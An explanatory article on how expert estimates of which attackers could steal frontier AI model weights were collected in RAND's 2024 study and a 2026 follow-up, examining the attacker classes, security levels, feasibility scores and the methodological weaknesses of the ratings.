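# Expert judgment on which attackers could steal AI model weights: how it is gathered, tested and recorded

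## Why are experts asked which attackers could steal AI model weights?

Model weights are the learned numerical parameters that an AI model uses to turn a prompt into an answer. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Companies that build frontier models, those that match or exceed the most advanced of their time, therefore have to decide how much protection the weights need, which depends on who could steal them and how. There are almost no public records of such thefts, so researchers ask specialists in security, intelligence and AI to estimate how likely a given kind of attacker is to succeed with a given method.

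The American research organisation RAND (2024) published a table of such estimates, called a feasibility matrix. Its rows are methods of attack, its columns are classes of attacker, and each cell gives a feasibility rating from 1 to 5. RAND used the ratings to help work out which protective measures a developer needs against each class of attacker, and later proposals for AI security have built on this scheme.

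### What a thief gains

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights avoids the large expense of training it and pays only to run it, which is cheap. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time, and these sums leave out much of the spending on staff and infrastructure. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but an engineer can memorize that and leave with it, and the weights may reveal part of it.

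A stolen copy also escapes the developer's control. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, explains that developers monitor how customers use a model over the internet and train it to refuse harmful requests. Nobody monitors a copy on the thief's own machines, and a little further training removes the refusals. When Rodriguez asked whether newer models would soon make a stolen one worthless, Nevo said it depends on the thief's purpose. In economic competition between countries, a stolen model loses value over time, though it may still save years of work. But someone who wants to do serious harm can still use a model capable of it after newer ones come out.

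AI companies have other secrets worth stealing, such as training methods and design know-how, but these take more work to use. RAND's follow-up report on the theft of such secrets, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a stolen method is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a file of weights is ready to run.

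The file itself is awkward both to steal and to guard. It runs to terabytes, which makes copying easier to notice. Customers, on the other hand, expect the model to answer at all hours, so the developer cannot simply disconnect the weights from every network. (Where a developer has already published the weights, there is nothing left to protect.)

### Routes to the weights

An attack vector is one method that brings an attacker closer to the weights. RAND listed 38 of them in nine categories. Some are familiar from ordinary crime, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password, bribing an employee, tampering with a supplier's software or breaking into a building. Others are used mostly by intelligence services. A real theft would usually combine several vectors. RAND left out attacks on AI systems that are unlikely to be part of such a combination, such as poisoning training data.

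### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

RAND sorted attacks into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5. The figures in the table are rough ceilings.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyist hackers |
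| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for insiders, significant access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
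| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

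Each class describes an operation rather than the organisation behind it. An attack by a skilled criminal group falls into OC2 if the group attacks at random or treats the target as a low priority. The same state can mount OC4 operations against many companies, more than 100 a year for the most capable countries, and reserve OC5 operations for a handful. RAND defined each class to have all the capacities of the classes below it. The steps between classes are uneven, with the budget ceiling rising tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3.

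OC3 is unusual because it groups a ten-person criminal team that has money and tools but no inside access with a single employee who has neither but is already inside. RAND puts them together because robust protection against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures overlap only in part. A developer that follows RAND's recommendations for this class therefore adopts both sets of measures.

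Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, mirror the five classes:

- SL1: a system that can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1).
- SL2: a system that can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2).
- SL3: a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders (OC3).
- SL4: a system that can likely thwart most of the standard operations that leading cyber-capable institutions run (OC4).
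- SL5: a system of which one could plausibly claim that it thwarts most top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5).

RAND worded its claims less confidently at higher security levels, and at SL5 it stopped short of "likely". For each level, RAND set a benchmark listing the measures it estimated to be the minimum, and each benchmark includes those below it. At SL1, the developer follows ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and access logs. At SL2, it keeps the weights only on servers. At SL3, it adds a programme against insider threats and requires authorised staff to access the weights through software that makes copying harder. At SL4, it isolates the weights' storage and installs hardware that limits how fast data can leave the storage.

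### Why past thefts cannot supply the numbers

Experts are asked because too few leaks of model weights are known to calculate how often attackers succeed. RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. RAND's matrix has 190 cells, one for each combination of 38 attack vectors and five classes of attacker. Two leaks are too few to estimate a success rate for each cell, and a rate would also require the number of failed attempts.

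Thefts of things other than model weights provide some evidence. RAND looked for real attacks on digital systems that used each vector, and found that attackers had used the vast majority of them. But an example shows only that a method has worked at least once, on some target. A developer cannot infer from it how often the method works, or whether a small criminal group could have carried out the same attack.

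Secrecy makes the public record of attacks misleading as well as thin. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted reported that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Attacks that do become public often do so late. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which investigators attributed to a Russian espionage group, the intruders had about 14 months of undetected access to their victims' networks, as Nevo told Rodriguez, and outsiders still do not fully know what they took. Fewer cases are known for more capable attackers, and RAND concluded that an analysis built only on detected operations would systematically underestimate advanced attacks. Some experts have seen cases that nobody will publish, which is another reason to ask them.

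AI models are also new targets, and some attack vectors exist only because of them. In model extraction, for example, an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers. Most of RAND's experts agreed that the feasibility of these AI-specific vectors was very uncertain, both at the time and for the future. RAND flagged all five of them, along with social engineering and password cracking, as attacks whose nature could change very rapidly. Even if a long record of past attacks existed, it would therefore be of limited use here.

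Security analysts sometimes estimate what an attack costs instead of how often it happens. If a way to take control of a computer through the Chrome browser costs 500,000 dollars to buy or develop, then presumably only attackers with that much money are a threat. RAND objected that this reasoning fails for states and other persistent attackers, which routinely develop such tools and reuse them many times, so the next attack costs them much less than the full price. Estimating what a state would actually spend and risk also requires someone who knows how states operate.

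### How a rating becomes a requirement

The ratings matter because RAND's rule uses them to decide where each security measure first appears in the benchmarks. A measure that protects against a given attack vector first appears at the lowest security level whose attacker class scores above 1 on that vector. A score of 1 means a chance of success of at most 20 percent.

Side-channel attacks infer secrets from physical traces of a computer's work, such as its power consumption or the sounds it makes. In the matrix of RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, they score 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 for OC1 to OC5. OC4 is the first to score above 1, so protection against these attacks starts at SL4. If the experts had given OC4 a 1, the rule would have placed that protection in SL5. If they had given OC3 a 2, it would have been in SL3, and every developer preparing for criminal groups and insiders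 would have had to consider it.

Sorting all 38 vectors by this rule gives the following picture.

| Level at which protection enters | Vectors | Vectors that enter on a score of exactly 2 | Example, with scores for OC1 to OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 10 | 7 | Social engineering: 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 |
| SL2 | 5 | 5 | Services and equipment the organisation uses: 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 |
| SL3 | 14 | 10 | Bribes and cooperation: 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 |
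| SL4 | 8 | 5 | Side-channel attacks: 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 |
| SL5 | 1 | 1 | Military takeover: 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 |

For 28 of the 38 vectors, lowering a single cell by one point would move the protection to a higher level or, for military takeover, out of the scheme. The last two rows list nine vectors that only state-level attackers can feasibly use, though RAND counts eight in its text.

As well as applying the rule, RAND considered how measures interact and whether the first layer of defence needed a second behind it, and it revised the benchmarks through repeated consultation with experts. A changed rating can therefore change a requirement, but won't necessarily do so. RAND presented the benchmarks as information for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

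Still, moving to a higher level can disrupt a company's work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that protecting training methods at the first two levels would impose little burden on a company, while the top two would probably reshape how it works and might require government help. Some of the facilities for the highest level would take years to build, so a developer that waits for better evidence on whether it needs them may start too late. But building them because of an inflated rating would slow its research unnecessarily.

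The scheme has spread beyond the study that introduced it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker classes unchanged and rated 44 attack vectors, six of them new, against them. Nevo's policy proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, sets the top level as the goal and reuses the list of vectors. Developers have also made their own commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists weight security as an element of 11 published company policies. Such policies often state which attackers a model should be safe from, and RAND offered its levels as a rough blueprint for the security measures this would require.

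The quality of the judgments depends a good deal on how researchers collect them. RAND used interviews, rounds of feedback and workshops. When researchers ask experts informally, whoever is available answers slightly different questions, and nobody else can retrace how the answers were combined. In structured expert elicitation, researchers decide in advance what to ask, which experts to choose, what form the answers should take and how to combine them. They record all four decisions so that others can see how far the experts disagreed and check the result.

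## How were the published feasibility ratings produced?

RAND built its feasibility matrix from interviews, feedback on drafts and workshops with 32 experts, mostly security and AI specialists from government and industry. The experts had written definitions of what to rate, but much of the rest of the process was informal, and outsiders cannot retrace how their answers became a particular score. The 2026 follow-up used a more formal procedure, but it covered the theft of know-how, so its ratings do not apply directly to weights.

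The 2024 study had four stages. The researchers defined the classes of attacker, listed the attack vectors, rated each vector for each class, and assigned protective measures to security levels. They consulted experts at every stage. An interim report published in 2023 listed approximately 40 vectors, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, and the final report listed 38.

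### The interview questions

An appendix to the study lists the questions for the first interviews. RAND calls the protocol informal. Interviewers varied the wording, followed up on answers, and sometimes skipped questions to concentrate on what a particular expert knew.

After a short description of the study's goals, the interviewers asked what the expert thought of its scope. They then asked which methods of attack the developers of frontier models should be addressing, and followed up with narrower questions:

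- Are any of these methods unique to model weights, or especially relevant to one setting, such as training or research?
- Are any of them important but underappreciated by AI companies?
- Are there publicly available examples of attackers using them successfully, especially the more controversial or advanced ones?

A parallel set of questions covered security measures, including which ones the expert would most recommend after weighing the benefits against drawbacks such as lost productivity.

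None of these questions calls for a probability or a score. The first interviews collected attack vectors, examples and priorities, and the ratings came from separate exchanges. The figure of 32 interviews is therefore not the number of completed sets of ratings, and the matrix does not show how many experts contributed to each score.

The interviews were also not independent. After gathering some suggestions, the researchers asked later interviewees about the more prominent or controversial ones, and they asked each expert whom else to talk to. This helps find gaps in a list and people who can fill them, but when a later expert agreed with an earlier one, that is weaker evidence than if both had raised the point unprompted.

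In later contacts, which did not follow the protocol, the researchers asked for comments on the attacker classes and for additions and objections to the list of vectors. They also sent out the ratings table to be filled in or corrected, and successive drafts of the security benchmarks.

### How an attack vector got onto the list

RAND took its candidates mainly from published literature and the experts' suggestions. A candidate had to meet only one of three conditions to enter the final list:

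- The researchers found evidence of successful use in the real world.
- A majority of the experts who commented on the vector considered it nascent but likely. Several AI-specific vectors met this condition.
- Multiple experts testified that real attacks had taken place but that the evidence was not public. This applied to a small number of advanced vectors that some states use.

In the few cases without direct evidence, the researchers gave similar or analogous examples.

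Most of the list is based on documented attacks, which readers can look up, so it is more reliable than the scores beside it. Readers have to take testimony about secret attacks on trust. The condition about nascent vectors counts only the people who commented, so a few people could be enough to meet it. The rule also excludes any attack that nobody has documented, predicted or been willing to mention. RAND assumed that such attacks exist, particularly among states, so the matrix is probably missing some rows.

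MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used list of attackers' tactics and techniques, and ATLAS, its counterpart for AI systems, influenced how the researchers structured their own catalogue. They chose not to adopt either one because they wanted to focus on the theft of weights and to spare readers outside the security industry extra terminology.

### From first estimates to final scores

Each score stands for a range of probabilities.

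| Score | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20 percent |
| 2 | 20 to 40 percent |
| 3 | 40 to 60 percent |
| 4 | 60 to 80 percent |
| 5 | More than 80 percent |

RAND gave the experts written definitions so that they would all answer the same question. Under these definitions, an attack succeeds if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if the attacker does not reach them. The experts first gave their own estimates. In later rounds, the researchers showed them the resulting tentative scores and asked whether these were accurate and what should change. Seeing an existing score can pull people's answers towards it. Finally, at the in-person workshops, the experts discussed the scores with each other and gave further feedback.

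Most experts commented on only a minority of the 38 vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to prioritize estimates they disagreed with or thought mistaken. This was a sensible use of busy people's time, but it means a score that drew no objections could be well supported or barely examined. An expert who skipped a vector may have agreed with its score, known nothing about it, or not got that far. If all 32 experts had commented on ten vectors each, the average vector would have had about eight commenters, and an obscure one might have had two or three.

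Some experts gave scores, while others gave ranges or remarks. RAND describes the published figures as a rough, rounded average of opinion, but explains that they represent a conceptual "center of mass" rather than a mathematical average.

Suppose one expert rates a vector 2 for criminal groups, another puts it somewhere between 2 and 4, and a third says that such groups do this all the time. There is no formula for averaging these answers, so the researchers have to decide what number the remark stands for and how much weight it deserves. Two careful analysts with the same notes could settle on 3 and 4. The difference between 3 and 4 has little effect on the benchmarks, but the difference between 1 and 2 can decide the security level at which a protective measure first appears.

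### When the researchers overruled an expert

RAND disregarded a proposed score if existing evidence directly contradicted it. It gives the example of an expert who claims that a vector is infeasible for a class of attacker, although attackers of that class are known to have used it several times. A rule like this was necessary because an expert may not have heard of an attack that is already on record. The researchers found that even some senior security experts did not know about certain offensive tools or presumed them infeasible, especially tools that well-resourced states use.

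Under this rule, however, evidence could raise scores much more readily than it could lower them. A known success can refute the claim that an attack is infeasible, but the researchers would need a record of many failed attempts to refute the claim that an attack is easy, and such records are rare.

An attack can score 1 and still work occasionally. One that succeeds one time in ten belongs in the lowest band, but if attackers tried it 50 times, they would succeed about five times. Those five cases would disprove a claim that the attack is impossible, but not a rating of 1. RAND describes vectors with a score of 1 as likely infeasible, which makes the two claims easy to confuse. If the researchers treated known cases as grounds for rejecting a 1, some vectors may have entered the benchmarks a level too early.

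RAND warned that the ratings in its matrix could also underestimate the threat, because capable attackers probably have methods that outsiders do not know and attackers will develop new ones. An upward bias from the known cases may partly correct for this, but nobody can say by how much.

### Reading the matrix

The rows below come from RAND's matrix and show the main patterns in it.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
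|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days (flaws that the vendor and the security community have not yet found or fixed) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Incorrect configuration or security policy implementation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
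| Intentional backdoors in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In each of the 38 rows, scores stay level or rise from left to right. This follows from RAND's cumulative definition of the classes, so it isn't evidence about attackers. How fast the scores rise is more informative. The average score across all the vectors is 1.3 for OC1, 1.6 for OC2, 2.7 for OC3, 3.4 for OC4 and 4.2 for OC5.

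The biggest step is from OC2 to OC3, where budgets rise sharply and the classes begin to include insiders. RAND scored each class by its member most capable of the attack in question, so an OC3 score may describe a criminal gang in one row and a disgruntled employee in the next. A developer concerned only about gangs can't tell from the matrix which scores to lower.

The score for bribes and cooperation rises from 1 to 4 at this step. Extortion has the same scores, and no other vector rises by three points between neighbouring classes. Social engineering, by contrast, is feasible even for an amateur with $1,000 and a few days, who has a 40 to 60 percent chance of success according to the matrix.

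Candidate placement is rated at most 20 percent likely to work for a criminal group (OC3) and more than 80 percent likely to work for a top-priority state operation (OC5). A plausible reason is that an agent needs time to apply, pass the interviews and earn colleagues' trust, and an OC3 operation lasts months while an OC5 operation lasts years.

Some rows level off well below 5. Configuration mistakes stay at 3 from OC3 upwards. The rating includes the chance that the weakness exists, which presumably explains this, since no amount of money lets an attacker exploit a mistake that the target has not made. Backdoors, meaning weaknesses that someone has deliberately built into an algorithm or product, reach only 2 even for the most capable states. But 20 of the 38 vectors score 5 for OC5.

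### How many attacks are beyond everyone but states?

RAND gives two counts of the attack vectors that are feasible only for more capable attackers. In the chapter on attack vectors, it counts eight that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 (a score of 1) but feasible for OC4 or OC5 (a score above 1). In the summary, it counts about a dozen that are infeasible for nonstate actors but feasible for states. RAND doesn't name the vectors in either passage.

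The nine vectors in the matrix that fit the chapter's description are:

- intentional backdoors in the access control system
- model extraction
- side-channel attacks
- evasion of physical access controls
- penetration of physical hardware security
- armed break-in
- military takeover
- candidate placement
- organisational leverage attacks

The count drops to eight if the OC4 score must be above 1, because military takeover scores above 1 only at OC5. The researchers may have reached their figure this way.

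A dozen is harder to reproduce. Raising the cut-off by one point, so that a vector counts if it scores at most 2 for OC3 and at least 3 for OC4, gives ten. The discrepancy does not affect the benchmarks, because the rule for placing protective measures applies to each vector separately. But anyone citing the number of attacks that only states can carry out should count them in the matrix.

### The 2026 study of know-how

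Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collected their ratings more uniformly. They say they followed the same five steps as the 2024 study, although that study sets out four. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten in their own time.

Two weeks before the workshop, participants received homework that defined the key terms, with worksheets on which they rated the feasibility of attack vectors and the effectiveness of security measures. The researchers used the answers as initial data and to shape the agenda. Because participants filled in the worksheets before the group met, a forceful speaker at the workshop could not influence those first ratings.

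The two-day workshop took place in San Francisco in May 2025. It focused on what counts as an algorithmic insight (the study's term for valuable know-how), who could steal one, and which measures meaningfully reduce the risk. Participants refined the definitions, rated the attack vectors and evaluated the defences. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

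The researchers also held eight remote 45-minute interviews to draw out the reasoning behind the ratings and validate the findings. Unlike the 2024 interviews, these followed a standardized protocol, which covered the feasibility of attacks, the effectiveness of defences and broader reflections.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then coded the facilitators' notes and the interview transcripts, labelling passages by theme from a fixed list. The list covers the speaker's professional role, the type of attack, the class of attacker, the security level, and reasons for high or low concern. One label marks passages where a participant's own background or motivation drives how important they consider an issue. Researchers can use such labels to check whether a worry came from many people or from one profession.

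Some participants completed only the worksheets. The researchers analysed their input numerically and did not code it for themes, so the ratings include some judgments whose reasons were not examined.

After drafting the framework, the researchers went back to the participants and consulted attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. They asked about missing or redundant vectors and measures, wrong descriptions, and unclear definitions.

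### A different list of vectors

To evaluate a possible attack vector, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied a test with five parts:

- Does it directly help an attacker to obtain or learn an insight?
- Is it feasible, or is there empirical evidence that it is?
- Does it require security measures that other vectors do not?
- Does it differ from the vectors in the 2024 study, or need modification to fit know-how?
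- Can security professionals clearly distinguish it from the others?

The 2024 conditions all concerned whether an attack happens in practice or soon could. The new test also covers whether a vector should have its own row, which helps prevent one attack from being listed under two names.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues class 38 of their 44 vectors as inherited from the 2024 framework. The 2024 list also has 38 vectors, but the names only partly match. About 30 of the vectors match an entry in the 2024 table. Another eight, including seduction and the removal of devices and storage, do not appear there under those names. Eight of the 2024 vectors, including password cracking and direct access to zero-days at scale, have no row in the new list. Some of the differences may come from splitting, merging or renaming vectors, but a reader comparing a vector's ratings across the two studies will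 still sometimes find no counterpart.

### Gap scores

The 2024 researchers asked experts how feasible each attack was, then worked out the required defences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to rate both the attacker's capability and the strength of the defence, and compared the two ratings to calculate "gap scores". These scores were meant to show where a draft security level was too weak or too strong, and they guided the final benchmarks.

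Suppose that experts rate an attack 4 for criminal groups and rate the defences planned for that level 2. If the gap score is the difference between the two, it is 2, and the level needs stronger measures. If the ratings were the other way round, the score would be −2, and the developer might be paying for protection it does not need. (The researchers describe the comparison only in general terms, so the subtraction here is an assumption.)

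The method shows an expert's opinion of a defence separately, whereas the 2024 study included it in the general discussion of the benchmarks. It also adds a second source of error. A gap of 2 can come from a capable attacker, a weak defence, or a group of experts who are pessimistic about both. Subtracting the scores makes sense only if the two scales have comparable units, so that a 4 for attack and a 4 for defence roughly cancel out. Gap scores are more useful for deciding which measures to discuss again than for measuring how much risk remains.

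### Yes or no, or one to five?

The 2026 study contains two accounts of how experts rated the attack vectors. In the methods chapter, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that experts rated each vector's feasibility on a binary scale, and that the researchers then aggregated the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. In the chapter on attack vectors, they write that experts rated feasibility from 1 to 5, following the 2024 method. The experts may have used one scale on the worksheets and the other at the workshop, but neither chapter mentions this. Readers can't use the scores to check, because the appendix that should list them is about another subject.

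The two scales measure different things. Suppose 20 experts all think an attack has a 55 percent chance of success. On the 2024 scale, each of them would give it a 3. If they were asked only whether the attack is feasible, and took that to mean more likely than not, all 20 would answer yes. The attack would then get a 5, if the share of yes answers determines the final score. If they all put the chance at 45 percent, all 20 would answer no and the attack would get a 1, although it would still be a 3 on the 2024 scale.

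A score built from yes-or-no answers therefore shows how many experts believe an attack passes some threshold, not how likely they think it is to succeed. A 3 could mean that half the experts were certain the attack would work and half were certain it would not. Yes-or-no questions are quick to answer, so a busy expert can get through 44 vectors and five classes of attacker. But the resulting scores do not belong in the same table as RAND's 2024 ratings.

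The question of scale matters because the two studies rate weaker attackers very differently. In the 2024 matrix, all five vectors in the human intelligence category, such as bribes and extortion, score 1 for both OC1 and OC2. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from OC1 to OC5. Attacks through the software supply chain also scored highly at every level in the 2026 study. In the 2024 matrix, the entry for outside code and infrastructure built into a developer's own software scores 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2.

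Part of the difference probably comes from what the thief is after. An employee can reveal a training trick in casual conversation, which isn't possible with terabytes of weights, and the 2026 list includes this and other vectors that need little skill or money. Know-how is also stored on many developers' machines, so malicious software has more places to find something valuable. The rest of the difference could come from the choice of experts, from real changes between the two studies, or from a yes-or-no scale that turned moderate probabilities into high scores. Until it is clear which scale the experts used, a developer protecting weights should not raise its estimates of amateur attackers based on the 2026 ratings.

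## What does "feasible" mean in the question put to experts?

In RAND's matrix, an attack vector counts as feasible for a class of attacker if it scores above 1, which means that a single operation by that class has more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding with it against an average technology company. A feasible attack may therefore still fail most of the time, and an attack that would work one time in six counts as infeasible.

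### The definition the experts received

RAND printed the experts' definition in a box of text beside the matrix. It has five main parts:

- **Attacker:** one operation of the class in question, under real-world conditions.
- **Victim:** an average technology company whose only security mechanisms are those available everywhere, equivalent to the SL1 benchmark. If the attack is aimed at a particular defence, the victim has that defence too.
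- **Success:** the attack directly contributes to the attacker's ability to steal the weights, even if the theft would require further attacks.
- **Probability:** the chance that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to go ahead.
- **Date:** the time of the study, since some attacks may become much easier or harder.

The experts' estimates then fall into the five equally wide score bands, from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (above 80 percent). The lowest band covers very different risks. An attack that works 0.1 percent of the time scores 1, and so does one that works 19 percent of the time, although the second is 190 times as likely to succeed.

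### An average company as the victim

The scores describe attacks on a company that has taken no special precautions. RAND considers SL1 insufficient to reliably stop any but the most trivial attackers. A developer that has reached SL3 should expect most of these attacks to work less often than the matrix indicates, but the matrix doesn't show how much less.

This is a reasonable starting point for deciding which protections to add, but success with one vector is not the same as stealing the weights. SL1, the lowest level, is supposed to thwart amateurs. According to the social engineering score, an amateur still has a 40 to 60 percent chance of tricking the staff of a company that meets the SL1 benchmark. Both can be true because the amateur may get an employee's password and then get no further.

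How an expert pictures the target matters most for attacks that require little skill. In their study of know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concluded that attacks anyone can carry out, such as using exposed passwords or misconfigured systems, succeed mainly because of human and process failures at the target. Two experts who agree completely about the attacker could still give different scores if one imagines the average technology company as a large software firm with a full-time security team and the other imagines a start-up with 40 employees.

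Because of the exception for particular defences, the assumed victim changes from row to row. For the most capable states (OC5), digital access to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, scores 4, while exploiting a configuration mistake scores 3. The first score is for a victim that has isolated its network, while the second includes the chance that there is no mistake to exploit, so the scores don't show that an isolated network is easier to get into than a carelessly configured one. Comparing attackers within a row is safer than comparing one row with another.

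RAND also assumed, for most of its analysis of state attackers, that the attacker is a foreign country trying to steal the weights in secret. Protecting the weights is considerably harder for a developer based in a country whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

### What counts as success?

RAND gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker run code on a random company device. It counts the attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other attacks have to follow, and as a failure if the device has no useful permissions.

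Many cases lie in between. Suppose a criminal group pays an engineer to describe where the company stores its weights and who can access them. The group now knows whom to target but still has no access itself. An expert who considers this a direct contribution will give bribery a higher score than one who counts only a working login. Neither expert is estimating the chance of a complete theft, which depends on how several such steps combine.

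### Three conditions in one number

The probability in the definition is a product:

P(success) = P(the weakness exists) × P(the attacker can exploit it, if it exists) × P(the attacker is willing, if both are true)

Very different situations can therefore lead to the same score, as these invented figures show.

| Situation | Weakness exists | Attacker can exploit it | Attacker is willing | Chance of success | Score |
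|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies have the weakness | 40% | 90% | 90% | 32% | 2 |
| The attack is technically hard | 90% | 40% | 90% | 32% | 2 |
| Attackers fear the consequences | 90% | 90% | 40% | 32% | 2 |

In the first case, a developer should check whether it is one of the few. In the second, it should watch for tools that make the attack easier. In the third, its safety depends on the attacker's fear of being caught or punished, which the developer can do little to control. A score of 2 doesn't show which case applies.

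The product can also be small even when each condition is more likely than not to hold. If each of the three has a 58 percent chance, the product is 19.5 percent, so the attack scores 1 and counts as infeasible.

Willingness differs from the other parts of feasibility because a government can change its mind in a day, whereas building a capability usually takes years. RAND narrowed the question of willingness by asking whether the attacker would go ahead if the attack were necessary to steal the weights. Experts therefore should not lower a score just because a state might have no interest in AI models, but they still had to consider the costs and risks to the attacker. Military takeover scores only 2 for OC5, the most capable states. Their armies could seize an office building, so the low score presumably reflects reluctance to use them. If a war removed that reluctance, the score could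 rise to 5 without any change in what those states can do.

Each class of attacker has the capacities of the class below it, but is not necessarily as willing to use them. A criminal gang might threaten an engineer's family, while an intelligence service with more to lose from exposure might not. If so, the chance of successful extortion could be lower for OC4 than for OC3, yet the matrix scores extortion 4 for both. If capacity and willingness had separate numbers, readers could see whether the experts thought states were as willing as gangs, or more capable but more cautious.

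### The most capable attacker or an arbitrary one?

RAND describes the attacker in two conflicting ways. According to the box, a score represents the actor in the class most capable of the attack, but according to the note under the matrix, it represents "a single arbitrary actor" from the class.

The conflict matters most for OC3, which contains both outside criminal groups and insiders. Take direct physical access to sensitive systems, which scores 3 for OC3. Suppose an insider has a 50 percent chance of success and an outside group has 5 percent. (These figures are invented.)

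| Reading | Chance for OC3 | Score | Protection enters at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable actor (the insider) | 50% | 3 | SL3 |
| Arbitrary actor, if insiders run half of the operations | 27.5% | 2 | SL3 |
| Arbitrary actor, if insiders run one operation in ten | 9.5% | 1 | SL4 |

Under the second reading, the score depends on how common insider attacks are. The definition does not specify this, and there are no good figures for it. An average is also of little use to a developer, because any attacker it faces will be either an insider or a gang.

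The first reading fits the purpose of the matrix better, because SL3 is supposed to stop both kinds of attacker. The experts probably also used it for the published scores, since it was in the definitions they received. But anyone who reproduces the matrix with only its note will give readers the wrong definition.

Even a class with one kind of attacker covers a wide range of budgets. An OC4 operation may cost up to $10 million, but a budget slightly over $1 million already exceeds the ceiling for OC3. The most capable actor in the class is at the top of this range, while an arbitrary one could be anywhere in it.

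### One attempt or many?

Each score is for a single operation. RAND notes that the chance of at least one success is higher if many attempts are likely, but its rule for placing protective measures uses the single-operation score.

Suppose an attack has a 15 percent chance of success. It scores 1, so it counts as infeasible under the rule. If ten operations try it and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80 percent. That would be on the border between 4 and 5 on the same scale.

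All the attacks in the next table score 1.

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 15% | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the chance that any of ten attempts succeeds at or below 20 percent, a developer would need to hold each attempt's chance of success to about 2.2 percent. The matrix does not show which attacks with a score of 1 meet this standard.

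How much this matters depends on the class. Top-priority state operations are rare, so one developer may never face ten of them. Less ambitious operations are more common. RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, presumably against many targets. Amateurs are more numerous still.

What counts as one attempt is also unclear. An OC3 operation lasts several months, during which a criminal group could send deceptive emails to many employees. If each email has a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 works is 64 percent, again assuming independence. An expert rating a single email would give a score of 1, while one rating the whole operation would give a 4. The second score fits the definition, which refers to an operation.

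### Why attempts on the same target are not independent

The 80 percent figure is based on the assumption that attempts succeed or fail independently of each other. This is unrealistic for repeated attacks on one company, because their success all depends on whether the company has the weakness.

Suppose half of all companies have a weakness that gives each attempt a 30 percent chance of success, and the other half don't have it. A single attempt on a randomly chosen company succeeds 15 percent of the time, as before. But ten attempts on that company have only about a 49 percent chance of at least one success (0.5 × (1 − 0.7^10)). In the most extreme case, 15 percent of companies have a weakness that always works, and the chance remains 15 percent even after ten attempts.

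The results of earlier attempts should therefore change the estimate. If the first attempt succeeds, the company must have the weakness, and the chance that the next one succeeds rises from 15 to 30 percent. If the first attempt fails, that chance falls to about 12 percent.

The decision analyst Ronald Howard pointed out in *Risk Analysis* that unless someone is completely certain a coin is fair, seeing it land heads should make them expect heads more strongly on the next toss. He gave a similar example from nuclear power, where the failure of one plant in a group that seemed very safe can significantly raise the probability that a second will fail. Likewise, a successful theft at one AI developer should make others with similar systems more worried about their own.

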